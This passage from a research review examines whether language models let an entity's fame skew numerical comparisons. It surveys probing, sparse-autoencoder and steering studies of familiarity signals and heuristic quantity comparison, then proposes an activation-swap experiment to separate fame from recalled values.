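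The probes often predicted attributes they were not fitted on. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe fitted on birth years did. Some correlations between attributes were stronger in the probe readings than in reality. Takagi and colleagues conclude that models encode real correlations but tend to amplify them.

The mixing was uneven, with the area probe tracking population more than the population probe tracked area. In Llama 3.1 8B, the population probe's correlation with population was above 0.7 after controlling for area, and its correlation with area was below 0.3 after controlling for population. With the same controls, the area probe's correlation was below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population. If fame affected the model's internal estimate of length as population seems to affect its estimate of area, the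 estimate for a famous river could be too high.

However, the probe itself could produce the apparent amplification. Suppose the hidden states contained a place's exact population and nothing about its area. The best probe for area would predict it from population, because populous places tend to be large. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with population, although the real correlation between area and population is about 0.57. This would happen even though the model hadn't mixed the two quantities.

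In a second experiment, Takagi and colleagues put unrelated questions with numerical answers before the target question. The models tended to give larger answers when the numbers in these examples were larger, even after controlling for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. With eight examples, the probe readings also varied with the irrelevant numbers. In larger models, these readings were less closely related to the final answer.

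This shows that irrelevant information can shift a model's numerical answers, which makes it more plausible that fame can distort them. But the study didn't vary fame, and a number written in the prompt may affect the model differently than a familiar name does. The evidence linking the internal readings to the answers is also correlational.

### Having the information but using coarser cues

A model can also make a poor comparison when it doesn't need to recall anything. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The answer depends on the sign of

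log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂,

where *r* is the number and *s* is the size of its unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the result is about −0.04 in base-10 logarithms, so the second quantity is slightly larger. The number 110 favours the wrong answer, while the unit favours the right one.

Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger and fell sharply when the two were close. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in that preference they could explain for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close pairs, one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other.

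| Information used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Each quantity converted to a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| All the separate cues tested | 88.6% | 68.7% |

Replacing the parts of the model's hidden states associated with the number and unit differences changed its answers as predicted more often than replacing the parts associated with the converted quantities.

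The table puts exact comparison at a slight disadvantage, because the prediction uses the exact difference as a linear term but the number and unit cues as yes-or-no variables. This probably doesn't explain the result for close pairs, where the models often answer wrongly and the simple cues still predict their preferences well.

The finding supports the idea behind outweighing, since a model can have all the information it needs and still rely on coarser cues. But a number and its unit are both parts of a quantity, so combining them badly is an error in calculation, whereas fame isn't part of a river's length. The experiment doesn't show that a model would add fame to the calculation, or that it would retrieve two lengths if they weren't in the prompt.

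### Internal signals of familiarity

Fame can affect a choice only if the model has some internal signal of how familiar a name is. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a related signal in Gemma 2 models. It classed a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

Researchers examined the model's hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity tested. For instance, the main "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the main "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan".

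Adding the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all the test questions, and could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

The "unknown" feature also disrupted the components that carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Familiarity may therefore affect whether a model retrieves a value and also compete with that value once retrieved. An experiment that changes familiarity and observes only the final choice can't separate these effects.

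Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a similar effect in Gemma-4-12B. Moving the hidden state along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and lower it from 73% to zero for unknown ones.

But this kind of signal may not measure degrees of fame. The probes separated real entities from invented ones in every model family, but their correlation with popularity was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish. Most comparison questions involve two real names, so a signal that only separates real names from invented ones might not bias the answer toward either.

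Familiarity can also be present without recall. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish models on famous and obscure athletes. A measure of internal activity separated the two groups almost perfectly, with scores of 0.971 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. By the strictest standard, however, the smallest model answered correctly for none of the 42 well-known entities, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. A model could therefore have a strong signal of fame but no value to compare, as the no-retrieval explanation requires.

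Activity associated with recall also does not guarantee that the value is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall, not truthfulness. It divides Llama-3-8B's false answers into two classes. One class becomes more common as subjects become more popular, rising from 1% of answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular.

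### Telling recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to identify recall from the traces it leaves inside the model. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have recalled her birthplace or inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name. Their method, PRISM, sorts completions into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text that doesn't answer a factual query. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

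They then disrupted the information about the subject and restored parts of the model's activity one at a time. Middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for recalled facts. Late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more for guesses, and no single location was decisive for heuristic answers. A small classifier used these measurements to identify the correct category 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

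PRISM can't be applied directly to fame, because it uses Wikipedia page views to decide whether a model is likely to have memorised a fact. Its heuristic examples also use invented people. The classifier may therefore partly be separating famous names from unfamiliar ones. For comparison questions, a better test would count a value as recalled if the model gives it consistently, and would match recalled and unrecalled cases on fame.

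Saynova and colleagues also mixed completions from recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal shares. The overall result looked much like recall, although about two thirds of the completions came from heuristics or guesswork. An average across many comparison questions could likewise resemble recall even if the model used shortcuts for many of them.

### The decisive experiment

The most informative experiment would change a model's fame signal while keeping its internal values for the attribute fixed, and then change the values while keeping fame fixed. To see why both halves are needed, suppose the log-odds that the model names the Alder are

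*L* − *F*,

where *L* is the push towards the Alder from the retrieved lengths and *F* is the push towards the Brill from fame. The invented values below give all four explanations the same behaviour at the start.

| Explanation | *L* | *F* | Names the Alder normally | With fame removed and lengths fixed | With lengths removed and fame fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 38% |
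| Outweighing | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% | 73% | 18% |
| Weak retrieval | 0.2 | 0.7 | 38% | 55% | 33% |
| Distortion | −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 38% | 50% |

Under distortion, *L* is negative because fame has already made the model's internal value for the Brill's length greater than its value for the Alder's. Removing fame before the model retrieves the lengths could therefore correct the answer, which is also the result expected under outweighing. Keeping the internal lengths fixed while removing fame avoids confusing the two.

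Outweighing and weak retrieval differ only in degree, so researchers would also need to compare the strength of *L* with its usual strength when the model correctly answers pairs with a similar gap. Real cases may combine several explanations. For example, fame might slightly raise the model's internal estimate of the Brill's length and also directly bias the model towards choosing it.

Researchers could run the experiment by replacing the Brill's hidden state with that of a much less famous river to which the model assigns the same length, using a probe to check that the internal length hasn't changed. They could then repeat the swap with a river as famous as the Brill but of a different length. The questions should include both "longer" and "shorter" wordings and both orders of the names.

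Pushing hidden states along separate directions for fame and length would be simpler but harder to interpret. Takagi and colleagues' results suggest that these directions may overlap, so a push meant to change fame could also change length. A large push could also have effects that never occur in normal use, and Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as large as the hidden states themselves.

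The direction that best detects fame may also be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best directions for detecting and changing a concept differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So if steering along a fame probe's direction had no effect, that would be only weak evidence that fame doesn't matter.

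A search found no study that ran this experiment on comparison questions, though one may exist that describes it in other terms. El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the attribute but didn't test fame. Ferrando and colleagues changed familiarity, as did Brzezinka, but both studies measured refusals and invented answers instead of choices between two entities. The open models that Lehmann and colleagues tested would be well suited to combining these approaches, since the numbers those models stated can already be used to find pairs in which fame and recall favor different answers.
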